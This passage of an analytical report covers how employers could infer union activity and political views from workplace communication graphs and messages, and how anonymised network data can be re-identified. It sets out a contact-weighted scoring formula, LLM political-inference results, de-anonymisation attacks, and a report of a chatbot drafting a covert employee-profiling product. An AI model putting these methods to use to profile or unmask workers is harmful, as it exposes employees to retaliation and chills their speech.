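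The claim about personal data is harder to assess. The inputs come from individuals, who wrote the comments and answered the questions. Amazon tells managers that the keyword analysis allows a "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion", which could mean the night shift at one warehouse or a handful of people whom a manager would recognise. The spreadsheets also list "internal activists" as a source of organising at some sites, including a Staten Island sorting centre and an air hub in San Bernardino, California. The journalists who describe these entries mention no names beside them. Amazon may well be right that Atlas scores no individual, but someone at those sites must have noticed that particular workers were organising.

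Other employers have gone further. EPIC reports that consultants hired to keep unions out of hospitals compiled dossiers on individual employees and scored each one's union risk. They described some as "lazy" or "money-oriented" and collected information about their families and finances. EPIC's description does not mention records of who emailed whom.

No published account of these tools lists a workplace graph as an input. Whole Foods used facts about stores and neighbourhoods, and the known inputs to Amazon's Atlas are mostly comments, incidents and working conditions. Google's extension checked calendar events one at a time. Only the undefined "Union Relationship Map" in Amazon's 2020 memo has a name that suggests a network. But journalists have named fewer than twenty of Atlas's hundreds of inputs, so the rest could include contact data.

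These cases are also a poor guide to offices, where employers would have far more network data than in a shop or warehouse. The Google dispute shows that some office staff suspect their employer of monitoring them through their calendars, but it is not a documented case of such monitoring. An employer who secretly used a graph this way would also have good reason not to disclose it, since doing so can break labour or privacy law.

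None of the research discussed so far has tested whether a graph can detect organising. Such a test would require a firm's communication records and a reliable list of who was organising, and workers would be unwise to give that list to anyone connected with the records.

### Surveillance in union elections and organisers' private channels

Electronic surveillance has become more common during union campaigns, according to surveys of lead organisers in samples of American union elections by Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labour researcher at Cornell University. The share of elections in which organisers reported electronic surveillance by the employer rose from 14% to 32% between 1999 and 2021. The true figures could be higher, because organisers may miss some surveillance, or lower, because they may suspect monitoring that is not there. The category is broad, so the rise is not evidence that employers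 analysed networks.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Unions and Labor Standards* lists data analytics, employee surveys, covert surveillance and heat maps among employers' increasingly sophisticated ways of avoiding unions. The institute, an American research group sympathetic to unions, argues that employers' tactics create a climate of fear. Even inaccurate surveillance can have this effect, because some workers will keep quiet if they believe the company reads their messages, whether or not it does. EPIC also reports that HelloFresh, a meal-kit company, used AI tools to monitor workers' posts on social media, so employers may also see what employees write outside company systems.

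Organisers respond by keeping their conversations away from the employer. Guides for workers commonly advise them to use their own phones and encrypted messaging apps, and to stay off company email and chat. Employees of Google and its parent company announced the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021 after organising in secret for much of the previous year.

The OUR Walmart campaigns reached workers in ways that would not have appeared in a Walmart email log. Most of this work was in person. Organisers handed out leaflets at bus stations near the stores, visited workers at home and had brief, discreet conversations inside the stores. Dora Avila first met an organiser over coffee at Starbucks and later led a meeting at a pizza restaurant. The central Florida team first found possible supporters in online group conversations, then met them.

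Even when organisers use private channels, company records may show that they work closely together, because workers often get to know one another through their jobs. The records would show the same for two close colleagues who have never discussed a union. Messages on company systems expose far more, because compliance staff can read them. The organising drives that appear most clearly in an employer's data will therefore tend to be the least careful ones, and a model trained on those would be worse at detecting the rest.

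Workers identified as organisers can lose their jobs. In April 2015 Walmart closed its Pico Rivera store, the site of the most successful campaign in the study, and laid off the staff, citing a plumbing problem. When the store reopened six months later, the workers who had been most active in OUR Walmart did not get their jobs back. Shepherd and colleagues suggest that Walmart had recognised the campaign as a threat, but the closure alone can't prove that motive.

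Organisers' own records can put workers at risk too. OUR Walmart's database listed who had signed, who knew whom and what each person had told an organiser at home or over coffee. That is more than an employer could learn from email. Shepherd and colleagues have not made the notes public because they might reveal workers' identities. They say that labour organisations now collect this kind of data more systematically than OUR Walmart did.

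## Inferring dissent and political views

A union drive eventually produces signed cards or votes, but most disagreement at work leaves no such record. An employee may think the chief executive's strategy is foolish, or vote for a party the owner detests, without telling anyone at the office. An employer could guess such views by assuming that the employee thinks as their contacts do, which takes only a workplace graph and the known views of a few people in it. The employer could instead read what the employee writes, which takes access to the text of messages.

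### Guessing a view from contacts' views

Guesses from contacts rely on homophily, the likeness between connected people. The simplest rule averages the views of a person's contacts and gives stronger ties more weight. If yⱼ is 1 when contact j holds the view and 0 when j doesn't, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the tie between i and j, then:

scoreᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ yⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ

Both sums cover only the contacts whose views the analyst knows. The computer scientists Sofus Macskassy and Foster Provost proposed this kind of rule in 2003 as a baseline that more complex methods should beat.

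Suppose staff at Carla's firm circulate an open letter against new overtime rules, and the analyst knows how three of her contacts responded. The warehouse supervisor, whose tie to Carla has a weight of 3.0 hours, and a colleague in sales, at 0.6 hours, both signed. Her manager, Ana, at 1.4 hours, refused. Carla's score is (3.0 + 0.6) / 5.0, or 0.72, so the rule marks her as a probable opponent of the overtime rules.

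Most of that score comes from the supervisor, who writes to Carla to send her the overtime sheets. Without him, the score is 0.6 / 2.0, or 0.30, and she becomes a probable supporter, though neither result is based on her own opinion.

The rule also needs some known views to start from. A signed letter or public posts would supply them. In the United States, public campaign finance records can also indicate party preference, because campaigns must report anyone who gives more than $200 to a federal candidate, along with the donor's employer.

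Early research on this kind of inference used friendships on social media. In 2009 Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree published a study of 4,080 Facebook profiles from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology network. They found that the share of a user's friends who described themselves as gay men strongly predicted whether the user was a gay man. In the same year Jack Lindamood and colleagues tried to predict whether Facebook users around Dallas were liberal or conservative from their profile details and friendship links. They concluded that removing both kinds of information protected users better than removing either one alone.

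### Why ties between colleagues are weaker evidence

People often choose friends who are like themselves, but managers choose who works together on a project. Two engineers may exchange hundreds of messages because one tests the software the other writes, regardless of how they vote.

The difference matters a great deal when an analyst combines many contacts. Suppose that two views are equally common in a firm, that friends share a view 70% of the time and that project colleagues share one 55% of the time. An analyst who guesses a person's view from the majority of nine contacts will be right about 90% of the time using friends and 62% using colleagues, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These agreement rates are invented, and both results are too high for real networks, because contacts who know one another tend to agree and so provide less information than the same number of contacts who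 don't.

Survey research suggests that colleagues are politically mixed. In 2006 the political scientists Diana Mutz and Jeffery Mondak reported that Americans were more likely to hear opposing political views in conversations at work than in other social settings, such as their neighbourhood or a voluntary group.

Employers can still end up with politically similar staff. Emanuele Colonnelli and colleagues found that business owners in Brazil were more likely to employ workers who supported the owner's party. If nearly everyone at a firm votes the same way, an analyst can guess an employee's vote without any network, and the ties add little. Similarly, if the warehouse leans one way and the head office the other, a score based on ties may only identify where someone works.

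Voluntary ties at work, such as a regular lunch or a chat channel about a shared hobby, should reveal more about employees' views than assigned ties do. A graph that weights ties by hours will tend to rank these voluntary ties below those from project meetings.

Researchers have found homophily in workplace email for job titles and body mass index, but they did not test for it in opinions, which are easier to hide from colleagues than job titles.

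### Reading what employees write

Text gives an employer more direct evidence. A sentiment classifier is software that labels a message positive, negative or neutral, usually after learning from examples that people have labelled. A topic classifier sorts messages by subject, such as pay or a merger. An employer can combine the two to measure how negative messages about the merger are.

A message's tone can differ from its writer's opinion of the subject. "Thank goodness the merger fell through" is a cheerful message from someone who opposed the merger. Stance detection is the task of working out whether a writer is for or against something, and it requires software to connect the tone with its target.

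*Why Antiwork* (2024) describes a language model trained to recognise posts from the antiwork movement, an online community critical of modern employment. The researchers built it to find the causes of unhappiness at work, but decided not to release it because employers could use it to stop strikes, fight unions or falsely accuse workers of being against the company. They published only the posts labelled as antiwork, which makes the model harder to copy because training a classifier also requires examples of posts that are not antiwork.

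Withholding one classifier now offers less protection because a large language model can do similar work from a written instruction, without labelled examples. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a chatbot drafted a specification for a covert product that would profile employees, including their alignment with management and likelihood of complaining. The paper does not show that any employer has built such a product.

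Language models can also infer facts that a writer never stated. *SPARC* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Robin Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, occupation and income but not political views. The best model's first guess matched human annotators' labels about 85% of the time. The figure therefore measures agreement with people who read the comments, not with the users' own answers.

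*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of texts. The first came from 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. For the second, the researchers chose about 1,000 Reddit users whose comments were well received in a conservative forum and about 1,000 whose comments were well received in a Democratic one, then collected their comments from the rest of the site. To check these labels, five people read samples of the comments and guessed each user's party. Individually they agreed with the label 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote agreed 92% of the time.

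The researchers asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's smaller Llama 3.1, to name each writer's party and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They compared the results with those of conventional classifiers trained on labelled users. The table gives F1 scores, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Best conventional classifier, one text | 0.612 | 0.579 |
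| Llama 3.1, one text | 0.619 | 0.534 |
| GPT-4o, one text | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o, a user's non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o, a user's political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

From a single text, GPT-4o did only a little better than the older methods. It improved when the researchers combined its guesses about each person, using only those it had rated most confident. On Reddit, this raised the score for non-political texts from 0.606 to 0.799. The score was about 0.5 for texts with the lowest confidence rating and above 0.8 for those with the highest. Someone using such a model could therefore ignore most employees and act only on the confident guesses.

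GPT-4o's ability to infer political views from Debate.org arguments varied widely by subject. It scored 0.742 on arguments about religion and 0.698 on those about science, but did worse on sports, music and fashion. Its confidence rose when a text mentioned subjects with political associations in the United States, such as Tesla or Taylor Swift. If the pattern holds in offices, a model could infer more about employees' politics from a chat channel about cars and concerts than from their overtime queries.

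Lee and colleagues used public posts, not work messages, and their results probably overstate what a model could do in an office. Everyone in the test had declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum, and there were equal numbers on each side. An office also contains people who support neither party, don't vote or come from another country, and a model that must answer "Republican" or "Democrat" will be wrong about all of them. People are also usually more guarded in front of their manager than on an anonymous forum. But an employer may hold years of a person's messages, while the researchers had at most 100 comments from each Reddit user. Both models they tested date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

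### Sentiment analysis of workplace chat

Companies already sell software that analyzes employees' messages for mood. The best-known example is Aware, an Ohio company that Field described in *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI* (CNBC, 2024). Aware said that Walmart, Delta Air Lines, T-Mobile, Chevron, Starbucks, Nestlé and AstraZeneca used its products, and that it held about 6.5 billion messages from more than three million employees. It used customers' data to train its models.

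Aware sells two tools that treat employees' names differently. The analytics tool measures sentiment and "toxicity" in real time. It spends about two weeks learning what is normal at a company and then looks for changes. Jeff Schumann, Aware's chief executive, said it can't flag individuals by name. It can show, for example, that employees over 40 in one part of the country dislike a new policy because of its cost. Customers can add details such as age, location, division and length of service to make these comparisons. The software also draws what CNBC calls a company social graph, showing which teams talk to each other most. Nothing in CNBC's report suggests that Aware uses this graph to guess anyone's opinions.

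The eDiscovery tool searches chat for categories of serious risk that the customer defines, such as violent threats, harassment or, at a bank, insider trading. It can pass the name of an employee whose messages match to a person the customer has chosen. Schumann said that a customer could set up a policy for violent threats "or any other category". Because the employer chooses the category, it could use this documented function to look for criticism of management without new technology.

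How customers use these tools is less clear. Delta confirmed that it used both, and said it did so to follow trends and sentiment, gather feedback and keep legal records of its social media platform. AstraZeneca said that it used eDiscovery but not the sentiment analytics. Aware said that Walmart, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks used its technology for governance, risk and compliance, which made up about 80% of its business. Those four companies and Nestlé did not reply to CNBC. None of these statements mentions searching for dissenters or political views.

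Schumann told critics that Aware's models make no decisions or recommendations about discipline. When a model flags a message, he said, it supplies the context and the policy involved, and people decide what to do next. Jutta Williams, co-founder of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, pointed out that workers who lose their jobs over a flagged message may not see all the data behind the flag and so can't easily defend themselves.

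### Federal employees and hostility to the administration

The most serious allegation of a search for political dissent concerns the United States government. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported that Trump appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had warned managers that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, was using AI to monitor communication tools, including Microsoft Teams. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the monitoring included a search for language hostile to President Trump or Musk. A third person familiar with the agency said staff had heard the same.

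Reuters could not confirm that anyone had put the AI into use. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not answer Reuters' questions. After publication, the EPA said that it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. It did not say directly whether it was monitoring staff. Anonymous sources said that appointees had issued the warning, and the claim that the monitoring took place rests on what those appointees said.

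Two campaign groups have requested public records to find out more. EPIC (2025) wrote to the EPA, DOGE and the Department of Veterans Affairs, where *The Guardian* had reported similar surveillance. In March 2026 PEER (2026), which represents environmental staff in public service, asked the EPA for any keyword lists, sentiment markers or dashboards it used on employees' messages, and for any reports that scored staff on "ideological neutrality" or "agency alignment". The request does not establish that such reports exist. According to PEER, the EPA had still not explained in detail how it had set up its AI systems or whether it used them in personnel decisions.

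Officials can also get the names of critics without software. *Trump ally offered Zeldin dirt on EPA staff* (Bogardus, 2026) reports from internal agency records that the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, threatened to expose EPA employees who had criticised the president. In 2025 one of its analysts offered to give Lee Zeldin, the agency's head, the names and positions of certain staff.

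### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

In July 2026, a group of 26 current and former Meta employees sued the company over layoffs that cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. They allege that Meta used AI to choose whom to dismiss. In their complaint, quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), they say that Meta used a "constellation" of internal systems to score, rank and select employees.

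Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* that the systems described by the plaintiffs include Metamate, an internal AI assistant, and "second brain" agents that Meta trained on employees' own messages and documents. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta measured productivity from keystrokes, screen content, browser history, chat and email, and tracked how much each person used AI tools.

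The plaintiffs say that the systems kept scoring people on medical, parental or disability leave, that their scores fell while they were away, and that Meta then used the scores to select them for dismissal. The legal claims concern leave, disability and pregnancy. The press accounts describe no allegation that Meta inferred anyone's opinions, politics or friendships, so the case is evidence of a dispute over productivity scores rather than dissent.

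In the complaint, the plaintiffs say that Meta's dashboards grouped employees by how far they had adopted AI, with labels such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled", and that performance reviews depended partly on adoption. If this is true, an employee who avoided the tools because they disagreed with the company's AI policy would have scored badly even if nobody had inferred the disagreement.

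Much of the data allegedly came from a monitoring program called the Model Capability Initiative. According to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* (2026), the plaintiffs say that Meta announced the program in a low-visibility internal post by an engineer, and that at least some teams never saw a request for consent. Human Resources Director's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* reports that more than 1,000 employees reportedly signed an internal petition against the program. According to TechNadu's *Meta Tracks Employee Actions to Power AI Workforce Transformation, Reuters Says*, Meta says it collects the data to train AI models and not to assess performance.

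Meta denies that AI chose anyone for dismissal. Linh Doan, one of its personnel directors, told the court that business leaders made the decisions using documented criteria such as past performance ratings, location and job function. On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to pause the layoffs. *Wave of the Future* (Black, 2026) reports that he found the plaintiffs' evidence that Meta used AI insufficient because they "were not in the rooms where it happened". But he found that the plaintiffs had raised serious questions, and said that the accounts of Meta's witnesses would need to be tested during arbitration, the private process that employees had agreed to use for disputes.

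*US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 24 August the judge said the plaintiffs were unlikely to win a longer order preserving their jobs and benefits. The judge noted that they could seek an independent audit of the layoffs in arbitration.

### Misread messages and guilt by association

Software that looks for dissent will predictably misread irony and quotation. A simple classifier may count "Another brilliant decision from head office" as praise. A language model is more likely to recognize the sarcasm, but between two friends the same sentence may be a running joke about the coffee machine rather than a criticism of management. Quotation can make people look angry when they are only passing on other people's anger. A personnel officer who pastes grievances into emails, or a payroll clerk who forwards the warehouse's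 complaints about overtime, would look like one of the most discontented people in the firm.

Dialect is another source of error. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models for detecting offensive language on Twitter were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The models had learned this tendency from the people who labelled their training examples. A workplace "toxicity" score built in this way could make Black employees look more hostile than colleagues who said the same things.

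A classifier used to detect a rare view tends to flag mostly people who don't hold it, just as a forecast of monthly resignations flags mostly people who stay.

Tie-based scores are unfair in another way, because a colleague's actions can change an employee's score. If the colleague in sales withdraws his signature from the letter, Carla's score drops from 0.72 to 0.60, though she has done nothing. She can correct the score only by changing whom she talks to. If employees learned that contact with a known critic raised their scores, they would have a reason to avoid the critic.

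### Self-censorship

As in a union drive, employees may keep quiet just because they believe someone reads their messages. One of Reuters' sources said a manager at the EPA told staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, told CNBC that using AI to decide what counts as risky behaviour has "a chilling effect on what people are saying in the workplace", though this is her expert judgement rather than a measured effect.

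Researchers have measured such effects outside the workplace. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of government surveillance. In a 2016 experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government might be monitoring them online. Those who thought such monitoring was justified became less willing to voice opinions they believed most people rejected. Both studies concern governments, which can see more of a person's life than an employer does but can't end their job nearly as easily.

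Workplace figures mostly describe how employees feel about being monitored. AI Now Institute's *Your Boss's AI May Already Be Reading Your Slack Messages* cites a 2023 survey in which over 56% of employees felt anxious about being watched and 43% called it a violation of trust. Anxious employees can still write what they think, so a better test would compare what the same employees wrote before and after they learned about the monitoring.

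Self-censorship would also make the employer's data less accurate. If the critics at Carla's firm moved their complaints to their own phones, the messages left on company systems would be more positive, and a sentiment dashboard would show morale rising while it was falling.

### The case for listening to employees

Employers have good reasons to want to know what staff think. An annual survey can miss a problem that starts between surveys, and Schumann presents Aware's analytics as a way to learn about it immediately. Software that finds bullying or harassment in chat may also help people who are afraid to report it.

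Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at Qualtrics, distinguishes listening to employees from monitoring them in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026). Qualtrics sells employee surveys and competes with Aware. In his account, monitoring is often secret and leads to punishment, whereas an employer that listens tells staff it is doing so, reports only general themes, and never uses what it learns against anyone. His example is a company that tells staff at a quarterly webinar that it will collect the questions in the chat to learn what matters to them.

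Granger also says an employer should show that it acts on ordinary surveys before it asks to learn from chat and forums. It should explain what it does and doesn't do with the data, and use them first to improve employees' working lives. He warns that an employer who starts collecting data without explaining why will lose trust immediately and take years to regain it.

His conditions are hard to reconcile with another use he recommends. He says an employer trying to predict who will perform well or leave should combine behavioural data, surveys and written comments, because each adds something different. Unlike a report on general themes, a prediction about who will leave requires a record for each person. An employer that keeps such records can still promise not to punish anyone, but employees can't easily check whether it keeps that promise.

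In ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (2026), Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, says that many employers are open about their surveillance tools and involve employee boards in reviewing them. She says others track, rank and score their staff without making it clear to them, and some build "dossiers" to punish workers or to try to predict what they will do.

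## Whether removing names protects employees

Employers and software companies often respond to worries about monitoring by removing names from the data, as Microsoft does in the files that analysts export from Viva Insights. Other common safeguards are minimum group sizes in reports, limits on who can work as an analyst, an opt-out for employees, and random noise added to the figures. These measures can keep people inside the firm, such as analysts and managers, from learning about particular colleagues, but they hide nothing from the employer as a whole, which still has the original mailboxes and the personnel file.

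### What Viva Insights takes out and leaves in

Viva Insights replaces each email address with a scrambled string of letters and numbers. The resulting de-identified data omits names but keeps each person's records separate. In *Viva Insights Privacy Policies*, the Microsoft employee Jake_Caddes (2023) rates such data as riskier than group averages. Administrators can upload extra details about employees, which may include names or enough context for an analyst to identify someone.

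Email subject lines and meeting titles can also identify employees. Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings* explains how an administrator can list sensitive keywords to keep subject lines and titles that contain them out of query results. Those without a listed word can still appear. An analyst who sees a meeting called "Carla: return from leave" needs little other information to connect the record to her.

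The remaining safeguards in Viva Insights each have limits:

| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size of at least five | Covers charts in Microsoft's report templates and the group comparisons that managers see | The person-to-person file, where each row describes two people |
| Separate workspaces for analysts | Restricts an analyst to chosen employees and attributes | Analysts appointed earlier keep access to everyone's data |
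| Opt-out, if an administrator turns it on | Removes a person's email, meeting, call and chat measures from future results that have a row per person | Group averages, queries about meetings, and the person's use of Copilot |

The opt-out applies only to future results, so it does nothing about a file that an analyst downloaded last month.

### Working out who a row describes

Suppose a firm with 2,000 staff exports a person-to-person file that includes each employee's function, level and organisation (division). With 10 functions, 8 levels and 20 organisations, there are 1,600 possible combinations, an average of 1.25 people for each. If employees were spread across these at random, about 570 would have a combination that no one else shared.

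In real firms, employees are unevenly spread across combinations of job, seniority and division. Two hundred drivers may share one combination, while the only senior lawyer in a small division has a unique one. Replacing names with codes therefore tends to protect specialists, senior staff and anyone in a small office the least.

An analyst needs no special skill to match a row to a person, since they can look in the staff directory and often know the organisation well already. If the analyst leaves out the division, only 80 combinations remain, with an average of 25 people each, but then the file can't show which divisions work together, which may be the reason for exporting it.

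In a person-to-person file, identifying one person can help identify others. If Carla is the only payroll clerk at her firm, an analyst can tell from her job which code is hers. Every row containing that code shows the function and level of someone she has a tie with. If one of them is the firm's only warehouse supervisor, the analyst can identify him too, and then look at his contacts.

Some of the uses that Microsoft recommends require someone to match the codes back to employees' names. *Network Analysis Scripts*, Microsoft's page of free programs for analysing these exports, lists identifying informal leaders and discovering "high-potential employees" as uses. An employer must know who these people are to promote them or ask their advice. The page also recommends anonymising person-level data "when appropriate", which leaves the decision to the analyst.

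### Recognising people by their ties

People can still be identified from a file with no attributes, because a pattern of ties can be as distinctive as a name. In the seven-person network described earlier, Gus is the only link between two trios. Anyone who knows that could find him in a diagram without labels.

In 2007 the computer scientists Lars Backstrom, Cynthia Dwork and Jon Kleinberg showed how an attacker could plant a recognisable pattern in a social network before its data is released. The attacker opens a few accounts, links them to one another in an unusual arrangement, and links each target to a different combination of them. Seven accounts allow 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations. When the network's owner releases the data without names, the attacker finds the arrangement and identifies each target by its combination of links. Backstrom and colleagues tested this on data covering 4.4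 million users of LiveJournal, a blogging site. Seven accounts identified about 70 people on average, and so revealed which of some 2,400 pairs among them were linked.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, doubted that anyone could identify people on a large scale by planting fake accounts in a network before its names were removed, because websites check new accounts and real users seldom link back to strangers. An office would be an easier target because an employee already has an account and most colleagues answer email. Backstrom and colleagues also described an attack without planted accounts, in which a few users pool what they know about their own contacts, find themselves in the network with the names removed, and then identify the people around them. Narayanan and Shmatikov thought this realistic but limited to the users' existing friends. In a firm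 of 200, the existing contacts of a few well-connected employees might include most of the staff.

Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack used one network to identify people in another. They took a network of 224,000 Twitter users without names and compared it with 3.3 million users of Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They started from a small number of people they could already match. For each remaining Twitter user, their program checked which matched people the user was linked to and searched for the Flickr user with the most similar links. Each new match helped the program find more.

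The program correctly identified 31% of the people with confirmed accounts on both sites, wrongly identified 12%, and made no guess about the rest, so about seven in ten of its guesses were right. It did this even though less than 15% of these people's relationships appeared on both sites. *An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack* (2016) suggests that government agencies might want to join email and telephone networks in this way.

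Regularly giving employees new codes may not protect them. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, tested whether people's habits identify them in records from another period. They had 35 weeks of coded call and text records for 43,606 subscribers of a mobile phone company. They trained a neural network to turn each person's contacts in a given week into a list of numbers, with similar lists for the same person in different weeks and dissimilar lists for different people. They then simulated an attacker who has a known person's records from one later week and searches the coded data for the closest list.

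| What the attacker has for that week | Right person ranked first, one week later | Right person ranked first, 20 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own calls and texts | 14.7% | 5.8% |
| The same, plus the calls and texts of the target's contacts | 52.4% | 24.3% |

Creţu and colleagues tested whether a model could identify a person among 43,606 candidates. When the model used the records of the person's contacts, the right person was among its top ten candidates 77.2% of the time. Using 16 weeks of records instead of one raised the share ranked first from 52.4% to 66.0%. The model did worse in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that it relies on people's routines to identify them. The researchers also identified 26.4% of 587 university students from Bluetooth signals that recorded who was near whom.

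Someone in a firm would need a week of the target's real records to copy this attack. An IT administrator who can read the mail server's logs has those records, but most colleagues know only about their own exchanges with the target. A workplace has fewer people to tell apart than a phone network, which helps the attacker, but teammates may have such similar contacts that they are hard to distinguish.

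de Jong, van der Loo and Takes (2026), in *Fuzzy k-anonymity in complex networks*, argue that common measures of anonymity overstate the risk by assuming that an attacker knows the network exactly. They tested 39 networks, including a company's email among 167 people. They described each person by the number of ties the person has and the number of triangles, meaning pairs of the person's contacts who also have a tie to each other. A person counted as anonymous if at least one other person looked the same.

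If Carla has 30 ties and 100 triangles, and the attacker's information may be off by 5%, anyone with 29 to 31 ties and 95 to 105 triangles could be her. On average, a 5% margin of error made 64% of the previously unique people anonymous, and a 10% margin made 82% anonymous. The 5% margin gives less protection to a colleague with ten ties, because 5% of ten is only half a tie, so anyone mistaken for that colleague must also have exactly ten.

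One lookalike is weak protection, because the attacker still has an even chance of guessing right. The test also ignores job attributes, which would separate many lookalikes, and everyone beyond a person's direct contacts. In the earlier *A systematic comparison of measures for publishing k-anonymous social network data*, de Jong, van der Loo and Takes (2024) found that a little information about people further away exposes more individuals than complete information about direct contacts. The phone study found a similar jump in exposure when the attacker could see the contacts' own calls.

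In the 2026 study, the researchers also deleted up to 5% of each network's ties, choosing the ties whose removal would make the most people anonymous. When they assumed a 10% error in the attacker's information, the deletions made at least 99% of people anonymous in each of the 12 networks they could process in time. The groups in the networks changed little, but the list of the 100 people with the highest betweenness changed noticeably. An employer who protected staff this way could still look for silos, but would have a less reliable list of go-betweens.

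Replacing names with codes protects employees even less when the file contains what they wrote. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), AI agents with internet access used pseudonymous profiles or conversations to identify, with high precision, users of the technology forum Hacker News and participants in interviews run by Anthropic's AI interviewer. This would have taken a human investigator hours. An employer trying to identify who wrote an unsigned survey comment might have better text to compare it with, because it holds years of signed email from its staff.

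### Adding noise to a network

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one record. In a network, the record is usually a single tie. A method M meets the standard if, for any two networks G and G′ that differ by one tie and any set of results S:

Pr[M(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(G′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) makes the limit stricter. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing a tie can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely, and at ε = 1, at most 2.7 times. A reader of the result therefore can't be confident that, say, Carla has a tie to a particular driver.

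The standard way to publish a count is to add random noise:

published count = true count + Laplace(Δ/ε)

Here Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one tie could change the answer. Laplace(b) is a random number, positive or negative, whose average size is b. Suppose there are 400 ties between sales and warehouse staff. One tie changes the count by 1, so at ε = 1 the published figure will be off by about 1. That error is too small to matter to an executive who wants to know whether the two departments talk to each other.

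But if the firm publishes everyone's number of ties, adding or removing one tie changes two people's numbers, so Δ is 2 and the noise will shift each number by about 2. If Carla has 30 ties and a colleague has 28, the published list will rank them in the wrong order 28% of the time.

Betweenness scores need much more noise. When the seven-person network lost one tie, Gus's score fell from 9 to 0. In a firm of 200, one person could be the only link between a group of 99 and a group of 100, with a betweenness of 9,900, and losing one tie could reduce that score to 0. Noise has to cover the worst case, so at ε = 1 the formula would put every score off by about 9,900 or more. Researchers have designed methods that add less noise for particular questions, but the noise is meant to hide the effect of any one tie, and a go-between's whole score may depend on one tie.

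This version of differential privacy also protects only single ties. To hide whether Carla is in the network at all, the noise must cover every tie she could have. In a firm of 200 she could have 199, so the count of 400 ties would be off by about 199. Repeated reports also need more noise. For a year of monthly reports to stay within a total ε of 1, each report gets an ε of 1/12 and needs twelve times as much noise as a single report would.

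Microsoft's *Differential privacy*, written for the older Workplace Analytics, says Viva Insights first used the technique in the figures shown to managers and leaders. Microsoft now tells customers that, because of differential privacy, "individuals can never be identified" from those figures. Differential privacy does not guarantee this, because it only limits how much one person's data can change the odds of any given result. The limit depends on ε, and neither page gives its value. Microsoft does not describe adding noise to the person-to-person file, where it relies on codes instead.

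### The Productivity Score dispute

In 2020 Microsoft introduced Productivity Score, which rated how fully an organisation used Microsoft 365. It gave up to 100 points in each of eight categories, such as meetings, teamwork and network connectivity. During its preview, the product also showed each user's name and activity over 28 days.

On 24 November Wolfie Christl of Cracked Labs, a research institute in Vienna, pointed out on Twitter that employers could look up individuals and see, for example, on how many days an employee had sent email or used chat. According to ITPro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash*, critics called the feature a "full-fledged workplace surveillance tool".

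Microsoft had said that Productivity Score was "not a work monitoring tool" and that customers could anonymise or remove user information, so employees' privacy depended on an administrator choosing to do this. On 1 December Microsoft (2020) announced that it was removing names from the product. The five categories based on people's behaviour would report only on the whole organisation. The other three, which concern the health of devices, applications and networks, would keep device identifiers so that IT staff could fix faults. Jared Spataro, the vice president who announced the change, said Microsoft had never designed the product to score individuals.

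Microsoft stopped giving customers a separate record of each person's behaviour in Productivity Score, which goes further than replacing names with codes. It still provides such records in Viva Insights, where it expects a smaller audience of analysts, preferably with training in privacy. The Productivity Score records were a documented function, and Christl's criticism concerned what employers could do with them. The accounts of the dispute don't describe an employer punishing anyone over the data. Critics could object because the names appeared in a product that administrators could open and show to others. Employees are much less likely to hear about a coded file on an analyst's laptop.

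### What group figures reveal

A minimum group size stops someone from looking up one person's figure, but subtraction can sometimes recover it. Suppose one report shows that Carla's team of six averages 10 hours of evening work per person a month, and another shows that the team averages 8 without her. The totals are 60 and 40 hours, so Carla worked 20. Both groups meet Microsoft's minimum of five. Jake_Caddes warns of this problem with overlapping groups.

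Viva Glint, Microsoft's employee survey product, has a partial remedy. When a group is too small to report, the software also hides the next smallest group, according to Microsoft's *Viva Glint Ask the Experts series* (2024). If a department of 30 has teams of 20, 7 and 3, a manager who saw the scores for the department and the two larger teams could calculate the smallest team's score. If the team of 7 is hidden too, the manager can calculate only a combined score for the other ten people.

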